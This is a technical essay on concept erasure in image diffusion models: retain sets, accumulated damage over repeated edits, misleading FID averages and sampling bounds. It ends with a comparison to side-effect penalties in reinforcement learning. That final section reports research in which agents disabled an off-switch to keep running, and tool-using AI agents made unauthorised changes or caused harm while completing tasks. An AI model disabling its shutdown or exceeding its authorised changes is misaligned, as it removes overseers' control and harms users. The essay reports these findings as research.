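Thakral and colleagues also tested FADE on unlisted concepts using Imagenette, erasing one class at a time and measuring accuracy on the others. For "garbage truck", the protection list contained five other vehicles, so churches, gas pumps and parachutes were unlisted. Depending on the erased class, average accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.4 to 3.1 points with FADE and by 14 to 28 points with ESD.

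Erasing a single concept can evidently do a lot of damage to unrelated classes, and FADE avoids most of it. It's unclear how much of this is due to the list of protected concepts, because FADE also freezes the original weights, which may by itself limit the damage to unrelated classes such as churches.

### Imagenette classes missing from the word list

Adversarial preservation has no fixed list from which to hold out test concepts. Instead, at each training step, it searches a pool of words for the one that has changed most. Most of the concepts that Bui and colleagues used to score the method are not in that pool.

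The pool for objects starts from 3,000 common English words, and the test concepts are the ten Imagenette classes. Seven of the classes have two-word names, such as "chain saw", "gas pump" and "golf ball", so they can't be in a list of single words. Of the other three, "church" comes first on its own published shortlist, so it is in the pool. "Parachute" doesn't appear on its own shortlist, where it would surely come first if it were in the pool. "Tench" is almost certainly too rare to be among the 3,000 words. So "church" is probably the only class that the search could protect by name.

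In one run, Bui and colleagues erased garbage truck, cassette player, parachute, church and French horn, and aimed to keep chain saw, gas pump, tench, English springer and golf ball. They published the fifty words nearest to each erased class, and these lists don't include any of the five names to be kept or parts of them, such as "gas", "golf" or "ball". The search uses the nearest hundred words, so a few of these may be in the unpublished half.

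The method's preservation scores therefore mostly measure how well it preserves unlisted concepts. It preserves them only partly, since the top-five score on the classes that were not erased fell by almost 18 points.

Measuring how much damage the search prevented would require the same training on Imagenette without the preservation term, and the study doesn't include that run. Concept Ablation is a rough substitute because it erased the targets about equally well, and under it the surviving classes lost 31 points. By that comparison, adversarial preservation prevents 43 per cent of the damage to unlisted classes, or 33 per cent counting only the top guess. These percentages are only indicative because the two methods differ in other ways. They also don't show what share of the protection carries over to unlisted classes, since the study gives no scores for the words the search protected.

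The earlier experiments with a single protected word better isolate the list's effect. When Bui and colleagues protected only "road", every other concept they measured was unlisted, and those concepts kept more of their quality than when the empty prompt was protected instead. So some protection carries over to unlisted concepts, even from one word. However, the comparison has no listed concepts matched for similarity.

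Bui and colleagues' results on erasing nudity also hint at how the protection spreads. Their method removed the more sensitive body parts, but the model still drew feet. They suggest that the search protects words related to the harmless parts of the body. "Body" is on the shortlist for nudity, and its text similarity to "feet" is 0.64, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 for breasts and genitals. "Person", the other word they discuss, explains less because it is almost as similar to "female genitalia" (0.56) as to "feet" (0.57).

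### Objects, categories and attributes

The benchmark of Saha and colleagues uses 79 everyday objects from 11 categories, such as vehicle, furniture and food. Each prompt names an object and may also give it one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. Any of these attributes can be left out, so there are $4\times4\times4=64$ prompts per object.

For every target, the benchmark separates prompts for concepts that should disappear (the target, its subclasses and all their variations) from prompts for everything else, which should survive. Saha and colleagues also measure how far each prompt is from the target, using the cosine similarity of the text embeddings and the number of attributes that one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one prompt into the other.

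By both measures, images for the nearest prompts degraded most. In one published example, none of the methods could still draw a blue chair after erasing "blue couch". In another, erasing "red car" damaged images of a red bus. At best, most retain sets would contain only "chair" or "bus". A word's embedding also changes with the words around it, so a developer who lists "chair" should treat "blue chair" as an unlisted concept and test it too.

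Erased concepts often still appeared when the prompt used a slightly different name. The unedited model drew the target or one of its variations correctly in about 92 per cent of images, and the six edited models still did so in 23 to 35 per cent. Erasing a whole category mostly failed. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for cars, buses and their variations still produced a recognisable vehicle in 92 to 95 per cent of images, compared with 96 per cent before. In seven of the 11 categories, at least 81 per cent of such images still showed a recognisable member of the category, whichever method was used.

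In a held-out test, the same picture can count for or against the edit. If the target is "vehicle", a car that still appears in the image means the erasure failed. But if the tester had mistakenly put "car" among the unlisted concepts, the same car would have raised the preservation score. The tester therefore has to decide which subclasses belong to the target before looking at any results.

Saha and colleagues ran every method with its default settings and didn't vary the retain set. Their figures, such as the fall from 92 to 67 per cent with UCE, therefore show how much damage occurs but not how much of it a retain set would prevent. Amara and colleagues also kept the default lists in their benchmark of look-alikes and paired concepts, so their comparisons between methods can't separate the effect of the list from that of the algorithm. Either benchmark would be easy to extend. UCE takes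 seconds to run, so it could be run once with half of the 79 objects in its retain set and once with the set empty.

The benchmark also covers only everyday objects, not people, artists or characters. The paper states that it examines only closed-form methods and leaves out fine-tuning, but three of the six methods (ESD, SPM and AdvUnlearn) involve training.

Saha and colleagues found that erasing a target and its variations one after another can stop the target from coming back. When they did this with "couch" and its 63 variations, the couch disappeared more thoroughly than when they erased them all at once. They don't report how the long series of edits affected the objects that should have survived.

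### A hundred edits in a row

In practice, erasure requests arrive over time. A developer may have to remove one celebrity this month and another the next, each time editing a model that earlier edits have already changed. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (called the continual-erasure study below) tests this by erasing 100 celebrities one by one, with the same retain set throughout. After the 100 edits, the researchers asked a vision-language model to name the people in images of the erased celebrities and of 100 others the model was meant to keep.

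The study presents a method called CEASE and compares it with seven others, including Sculpting Memory, a training-based method designed for erasing many concepts. The last two columns of the table report results on 1,000 COCO captions, with the original model's images as the reference for FID.

| Method | Erased celebrities named | Retained celebrities named | CLIP score, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
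| Original model | 88.0% | 70.6% | 26.52 | 0 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 26.24 | 46.2 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 22.14 | 107.2 |
| ESD | 23.0% | 12.9% | 21.96 | 61.5 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 25.26 | 47.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 0% | 0% | 24.26 | 50.7 |
| UCE | 0% | 0% | 13.15 | 241.4 |
| RECE | 0% | 0% | 16.28 | 616.5 |

With UCE and RECE, no retained celebrity was still recognisable, and prompts of any kind tended to produce black or noisy images. The study's set-up strongly implies that the 100 retained celebrities it scored were the ones on these methods' lists, but the paper doesn't state this. If so, being on the list did not protect them. SPEED did much better, though it lost 16 points, compared with four when Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities in a single edit and used a different face recogniser.

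#### Why the damage adds up

For a closed-form method with a single target, each edit moves the output for a concept $u$ along one direction. Write the $i$-th change to the matrix as $\alpha_i\beta_i^\top$, where $\alpha_i$ is the direction of the push and $\beta_i\cdot u$ is how strongly $u$ feels it. After $N$ edits, the squared length of the total shift is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(\beta_i\cdot u)\Big\|^2=\sum_{i,j}(\beta_i\cdot u)(\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j)(\beta_j\cdot u)$$

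One hundred shifts of equal size add up to a shift 100 times as long if they all point the same way, but only 10 times as long if they are at right angles to one another. In the celebrity test, the shifts overlap because every target has the same anchor, "person".

Putting a concept on the list reduces its $\beta_i\cdot u$, but UCE never reduces it quite to zero, as Mickey's 14 per cent shift showed. Over a series of edits, the preservation term compares each new matrix with the one just before it rather than with the original. If one edit shifts a retained concept slightly, the term therefore doesn't pull it back towards where it started, and the next edit can shift it further.

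CEASE adds two constraints to SPEED. It puts the anchor among the embeddings that each edit must leave exactly unchanged, and it steers each new push away from the main directions of the earlier ones. The continual-erasure study tests the two separately:

| Version | Retained celebrities named | CLIP score, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 54.4% | 22.14 | 107.2 |
| With the anchor protected | 65.2% | 26.23 | 48.6 |
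| With pushes steered apart | 63.7% | 25.54 | 59.7 |
| With both (CEASE) | 65.9% | 26.24 | 46.2 |

The second row is in effect a test of adding one entry to the list, with everything else held constant. Adding "person" prevents 93 per cent of the loss in CLIP score on COCO captions, none of which were on the list. This is the clearest published case of protection spreading to unlisted prompts.

The benefit of protecting "person" probably doesn't generalise to ordinary entries on the list. All 100 edits push towards that word, so protecting it removes a source of damage that they share. Listing one more celebrity would not do this. The erasure also became slightly weaker, although the vision-language model still identified the erased celebrities in only 3.5 per cent of images.

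SPEED does worse on artists' styles. After erasing 100 styles, the CLIP score for the retained artists fell from 28.20 to 15.75 with SPEED and to 25.66 with CEASE. On a mixed set of objects and characters, CLIP identified the retained concepts in 66.2 per cent of images with SPEED and 71.0 per cent with CEASE, compared with 78.6 per cent for the original model.

The continual-erasure study gives a reason to check the images rather than only calculate how far an edit shifts each concept's embedding. By the study's measure of accumulated shift in the value matrices, UCE disturbed the COCO captions slightly less than CEASE did, yet UCE's images were far worse. (The published plot doubles UCE's values, which puts its curve above CEASE's.) The measure may have failed because it leaves out the key matrices, which UCE also edits.

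### What an average over COCO captions hides

In the celebrity table, Sculpting Memory and CEASE have almost the same FID on COCO captions, 47.5 and 46.2. But only 0.3 per cent of Sculpting Memory's images of retained celebrities are recognisable, compared with 65.9 per cent of CEASE's.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ranking reverses. Concept Ablation has the best FID of the edited models, 37.3 compared with 46.2 for CEASE, but it kept only 1.8 per cent of the retained celebrities recognisable, while CEASE kept 65.4 per cent. A developer who chose by FID alone would therefore pick a model that fails on nearly all the retained celebrities.

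COCO captions seldom name anyone, so they hardly touch this kind of damage. Even when some of the captions do mention a damaged concept, the way FID averages makes the harm nearly invisible. One part of FID is the squared distance between the average features of the two sets of images. Suppose an edit damages a share $p$ of the images and shifts their average features by a vector $v$. The average over the whole set then shifts by $pv$, which adds

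$$\|pv\|^2=p^2\|v\|^2$$

to the FID. With an invented value of 400 for $\|v\|^2$, damaging every image would add 400. Damaging one image in ten would add 4, and damaging one in a hundred would add 0.04. The rest of FID compares how the features spread out, and it too barely changes when few images do. If ten captions in a thousand mentioned an oboe and the edit destroyed the oboe entirely, the FID would hardly register the loss.

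An average CLIP score has a milder version of the same problem. If the score falls by 10 points on one caption in a hundred, the average falls by 0.1, which most readers would dismiss as noise.

FID also depends on the number of images used to compute it. In the main results of the continual-erasure study, CEASE has an FID of 12.3 on the retained celebrities. In a separate test of whether the order of the edits matters, the same method has an FID of 48.9 on the same task. The CLIP scores are nearly identical, at 31.59 and 31.57. The second test probably used fewer images. FIDs from two studies are therefore hard to compare, even when both use the original model's images as the reference.

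COCO scores still help detect general collapse, as happened to UCE and RECE after 100 edits. To find damage limited to a few concepts, a tester has to score each concept separately, using prompts that name it.

### Which models the evidence covers

The FADE and adversarial preservation results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Saha and colleagues repeated their benchmark on versions 1.5 and 2.1 and found similar side effects. The 100 successive edits also cover all three versions, but there the results changed a good deal on version 2.1, which has a different text encoder with embeddings of length 1,024 instead of 768:

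| Method, after 100 edits on version 2.1 | Erased celebrities named | Retained celebrities named |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8% | 75.6% |
| SPEED | 12.2% | 72.0% |
| CEASE | 34.2% | 69.6% |
| UCE | 47.0% | 68.2% |

UCE erased every retained celebrity on version 1.4. Here it kept most of them, but nearly half of its images of erased celebrities were still recognisable. SPEED was better than CEASE at both preserving and erasing celebrities, so CEASE's extra constraints, which helped a lot on version 1.4, gave no advantage in recognition on this task. UCE did not preserve objects and characters as well as it preserved celebrities, and accuracy on those retained concepts fell from 70.2 to 19.8 per cent.

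The same editing method can destroy retained concepts in one version of a model and leave most of them intact in another. A developer who finds that 60 per cent of the protection carries over to unlisted concepts in version 1.4 can't assume the same figure for version 2.1, let alone for FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5, which none of these tests cover. The continual-erasure study lists FLUX as a natural next step.

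## What can be claimed when the things to protect cannot all be listed

A developer who has finished an erasure would like to tell users that it harmed nothing except the target. A retain set can't support that claim, for these reasons:

1. Users may ask for anything that words can express, and the developer wants every harmless request to work as before.
2. Every list is finite. It leaves out most phrases and combinations, many rare names, and any word that people coin later.
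3. The preservation term in the objective measures changes only to the listed concepts, so an edit can score perfectly on it and still ruin any other.

So nobody can establish, by listing concepts, that all of them survive.

The second premise holds even for a list of CLIP's whole vocabulary, because some concepts, such as "golf ball", take more than one token. The vocabulary's 49,408 tokens form about 2.4 billion ordered pairs, though most are nonsense. In their NetFive study, Bui and colleagues describe the model's output space as infinite. The number of different prompts is finite, because Stable Diffusion uses only about 75 tokens of each one, but it has more than 350 digits. A faster computer wouldn't help, because someone would still have to write the list.

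Names coined later are a weaker part of the argument. CLIP splits an unfamiliar word into pieces in its vocabulary, so a new name is a valid prompt, but a model trained years earlier usually never learned to generate the new thing, so erasure can't damage that ability. The exceptions are new names for old things, and characters that people add to an open model by further training.

The third premise also needs a qualification, because some methods limit every change to the weights, for example by freezing most of them, and this reduces the damage to unlisted concepts too. But we can't tell from a limit on how far the weights move which pictures the generator can still produce.

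The argument rules out only one kind of proof, and it doesn't show that unlisted concepts are damaged. Other kinds of proof can cover unlimited numbers of prompts. An exact linear edit spares everything in the span of its list, though a span that covered every concept would leave nothing to erase. A system that runs the original model unless it detects the target does no damage on any prompt that doesn't trigger the detector, but the developer has to find out how often harmless prompts trigger it.

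### The case for a representative list

Even so, a defender of retain sets can argue that the list doesn't have to be complete. Concepts share visual features and weights, so protecting a well-chosen sample may protect the rest. Some evidence supports this. For example, protecting "road" alone also benefited other concepts.

The damage from an erasure is concentrated near the target, so a random list of concepts can easily miss it, even if the list represents the full set well. Suppose an edit badly damages 25 concepts out of 10,000. A random list of 100 has a 78 per cent chance of including none of the 25. A useful list therefore has to include many more concepts close to the target than a random draw would supply.

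To support the reply, a developer would need a matched comparison like the one in the previous section. The held-out concepts would have to come from the same population as the listed ones, and some would have to be close to the target. The result would also have to hold for several targets and more than one model. The published held-out results meet only some of these requirements.

### Three claims that need different evidence

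Reports of successful preservation can mean quite different things:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Every listed concept survives | A score for each entry on the list | One badly damaged entry |
| Most concepts in a stated population survive | Scores for a random sample that played no part in the edit | Many failures in the sample |
| No concept is badly damaged | A test of every concept, or a proof about the edit | One badly damaged concept anywhere |

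Most preservation scores in erasure studies measure how well the listed concepts are preserved. A good test on held-out concepts could support a claim about a population of concepts, but testing a sample cannot establish that no concept is badly damaged.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose that a developer draws 100 tokens at random from CLIP's vocabulary, tests them all and finds no serious damage. If a share $p$ of the vocabulary were badly damaged, the chance of this clean result would be $(1-p)^{100}$. For $p=0.03$,

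$$0.97^{100}\approx 0.048$$

A damage rate of 3 per cent or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3 per cent. But 3 per cent of 49,408 tokens is about 1,480, and nearly that many could still be damaged. The result also gives no information about phrases such as "bell cote", which the developer had no chance of drawing.

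For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of concepts tested. The last column assumes 200 images per concept.

| Concepts tested, none damaged | Highest plausible damage rate | Tokens that could still be damaged | Images from the edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,480 | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 490 | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 49 | 600,000 |

To rule out even one damaged token with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would have to check 95 per cent of the vocabulary, or about 46,900 tokens, because a smaller random sample would miss a single damaged token more than one time in twenty. The test would still cover only single tokens, not phrases made of several.

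The bound also depends on how the developer runs the test. The developer has to define serious damage in advance, as a loss relative to the original model, and the test has to detect it. If the classifier misses half of the damaged concepts, the bound doubles to 6 per cent. If one of the 100 concepts fails, the bound rises from 3 to 4.7 per cent, so a developer who replaces a failed concept with another draw without reporting it cannot claim the 3 per cent bound.

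The population sampled matters at least as much as the sample size. A uniform draw from CLIP's tokens gives a punctuation mark the same weight as "woman". A draw from the prompts that users type gives common requests more weight, and the bound then means that up to 3 in every 100 requests could be going wrong. This is probably closer to what users care about, but the generator could completely lose the style of an artist whose name few people type without much effect on the figure.

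Damage clusters around the target, so it makes sense to sample the concepts nearest to it separately. If the developer samples 100 of the 500 nearest concepts and finds no damage, probably no more than 13 of the 500 are damaged. A single sample of 100 from the whole vocabulary would probably include only one of those 500.

### RASteer's retain subspace

The gap between the universal claim and the evidence for it appears within a single paper, *RASteer*, published in October 2026. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) begin by requiring an erasure to preserve all other content, but concede in their limitations that their method relies on a predefined retain set and that "poorly represented concepts may still be affected".

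RASteer leaves the model's weights alone and changes the outputs of the cross-attention layers, called activations, while the model generates an image. It builds on CASteer, an earlier method with no retain set. CASteer finds a direction $f$ for the target by comparing average activations for pairs of prompts with and without it. It then changes each activation $c$ to

$$c'=c-\beta\,\max(f\cdot c,\,0)\,f$$

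where $\beta$ is the strength of the edit. The maximum works as a crude detector, because an activation that doesn't point towards the target stays as it was. The detector is unreliable, however. In one test by Wu and colleagues, it was triggered by 65 per cent of the activations from retained concepts and missed 21 per cent of those from the target. When they used this kind of steering to erase Sonic, the model drew Snoopy as an ordinary dog.

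RASteer finds a direction for each retained concept in the same way, and the span of these directions is the retain subspace. It splits $f$ into a part inside this subspace and a part outside. The overlap $o$, between 0 and 1, is the squared length of the inside part. RASteer subtracts a fraction $1-o$ of the inside part from $f$, rescales the result to length one, and steers along that direction.

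This protects the list well when the overlap is small. The steering direction's component inside the retain subspace shrinks in length from 0.32 to 0.03 when $o=0.1$, but only from 0.80 to 0.65 when $o=0.64$. The protection is therefore weakest when the list and the target overlap most, as they would if the list contained the target's close neighbours. Wu and colleagues accept this because removing the whole shared part could leave the target recognisable.

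The table shows how often CLIP recognised each concept. In these tests, the retain set was the other characters or artists that the researchers scored.

| Erasure | Concept | Original model | CASteer | RASteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Snoopy (target) | 98.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| | Mickey (listed) | 99.6% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| | SpongeBob (listed) | 99.6% | 92.5% | 98.8% |
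| Van Gogh, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Van Gogh (target) | 100% | 34.2% | 18.3% |
| | Hokusai (listed) | 100% | 96.7% | 91.7% |

On version 1.4, RASteer erases Snoopy better than CASteer and keeps the listed characters more recognisable. On version 2.1, RASteer preserves Hokusai less well than CASteer does, even though Hokusai is on RASteer's list and CASteer has no list. The list may not be the cause, because RASteer also erased Van Gogh more completely on that version and the two methods may have used different steering strengths. Still, even the claim that every listed concept survives needs to be checked again on each model.

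A comparison of RASteer and CASteer on COCO captions after erasing nudity comes closest to testing unlisted concepts. FID against the original model's images was 17.5 for RASteer and 17.8 for CASteer. LPIPS, which measures how different two matching images look, was 0.304 for RASteer and 0.351 for CASteer. Lower is better on both metrics. The improvement is modest, and the test can miss severe damage to a few concepts.

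"Poorly represented" could mean missing from the list or weakly learned by the model, and both kinds of concept are at risk. Wu and colleagues suggest building the retain set adaptively in future, which might produce a better list, though still a finite one.

### Side effects in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for its actions, faced the same problem several years earlier. A designer can reward a factory robot for making widgets, but can't write down a penalty for every piece of equipment it might break.

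Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a solution called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be completely random, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. With $R$ for the ordinary reward, $s$ for the current situation, $a$ for an action and $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent receives

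$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking the action, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect that the agent hadn't been told to avoid. In one world, the agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. The full method avoided the side effect in all five worlds. It used 30 random goals by default, but in the crate world a simpler version needed only five. They argue that so few are enough because goals are correlated, which means an action that closes off options tends to affect many goals at once. The defence of a representative retain set relies on a similar idea.

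The simpler version, which learned from experience and looked only one step ahead, failed a test in which the agent was supposed to leave an off-switch alone. Disabling the switch kept the agent running indefinitely, but the one-step comparison gave a penalty of only 1, when the full difference was 250. A penalty weight above 1 stopped the agent from disabling the switch, but it also stopped the agent from finishing its task in the other worlds. Another variant, which penalised only losses of ability, also disabled the switch, because staying on increases what an agent can do.

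Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the approach in SafeLife, a much larger game in which coloured cells live and die according to simple rules. The agent had to create or remove cells of one colour, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells, which the reward didn't cover. They used one auxiliary goal, which a neural network had derived from random exploration.

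| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% |
| Create cells, new cells appearing at random | 39% |
| Remove cells | About 75% |

The agent also earned 11 per cent more reward than an unpenalised one when new cells appeared at random. But the method did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised the researchers, and with a heavy penalty the agent stopped moving. On the removal task, penalising every change to the grid prevented more side effects but reduced the reward.

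For these agents, trapping a crate or being switched off affects a large share of all possible goals, so a few random goals are likely to reveal the effect. Erasing a spaniel from an image generator damages other spaniels but has little effect on buses, so testing a few random concepts probably wouldn't reveal the damage. Turner and colleagues speculated that goals somewhat relevant to the task would work better in harder environments. The equivalent for erasure would be a list weighted towards the target's neighbours.

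The other difference is that an agent's side effects interfere with one intended objective, which the designer failed to write down fully, whereas an image generator serves many users. One user may need a concept that everyone else can do without, and protecting most concepts doesn't help that person if theirs is not among them.

Tests in both fields can miss harm they don't measure. SafeLife counted only green cells, so an agent could have scored well while causing some other harm. An erasure test can likewise miss damage to an unlisted concept.

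Later work changed what the penalty protects. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes one follow-up that rewards an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, and others that consider what other agents, including people, can still do.

More recent studies measure side effects in AI systems that use software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and counted changes the user had not authorised. These occurred in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes its task but also causes harm, and warns that users may overlook the harm because the task looks finished. Similarly, an erasure can succeed in removing Snoopy but also ruin the generator's images of Pikachu.

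The office benchmark specifies what may change and counts any other change as damage, so it doesn't need to list every possible harm. This works when software can compare every file or record before and after. An image generator has no such complete set of items to compare, and many changes to its pictures are harmless.

### What a developer can do

A developer who has erased Snoopy can start by defining the population that the claim covers, because "other characters are preserved" is too vague to test. A better claim would cover every cartoon character with more than 500,000 Wikipedia page views, except Snoopy and those on the retain list. The developer would then report how many of 300 characters drawn at random from this population lost more than, say, 20 points. The report should also name the characters that failed, so that anyone who needs one of them can see the problem.

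A random sample is a poor way to find rare but severe damage, so the developer should also search for the worst cases. Comparing the two models' noise predictions takes far less computation than making 200 images per concept, so the developer can screen a pool as large as CLIP's vocabulary, as Bui and colleagues did. The developer could add phrases, the target's neighbours, things that often appear with the target and weakly learned concepts to this pool, then generate images for the few hundred entries that changed most. Finding no damage this way doesn't prove that there is none. The search results also shouldn't go into the estimate of the average, because the search deliberately picks bad cases.

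Publishing the retain list, with the exact wording of each entry, lets other people tell which of their test concepts are unlisted. If the method chose its list from a candidate pool or dropped entries, the developer should also publish the pool and the dropped entries.

Users will still try prompts that no tester thought of. When someone complains that the model can no longer draw a character, the developer should first run the same prompt and starting noise through the original model, which may never have drawn the character well. One confirmed complaint refutes a claim that no concept is badly damaged, though it barely affects an estimate for a large population. Receiving few complaints doesn't show that damage is rare, since many users will give up on a failed prompt without complaining.

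If the complaint is justified, the developer can test similar characters, add the damaged ones to the list and repeat the edit from the original weights, so that the shifts from two edits don't accumulate. They then need to rerun the earlier tests, because a new entry can move the damage to other concepts. The reported character no longer counts as unlisted, and publishing a new failure rate requires a fresh random sample.
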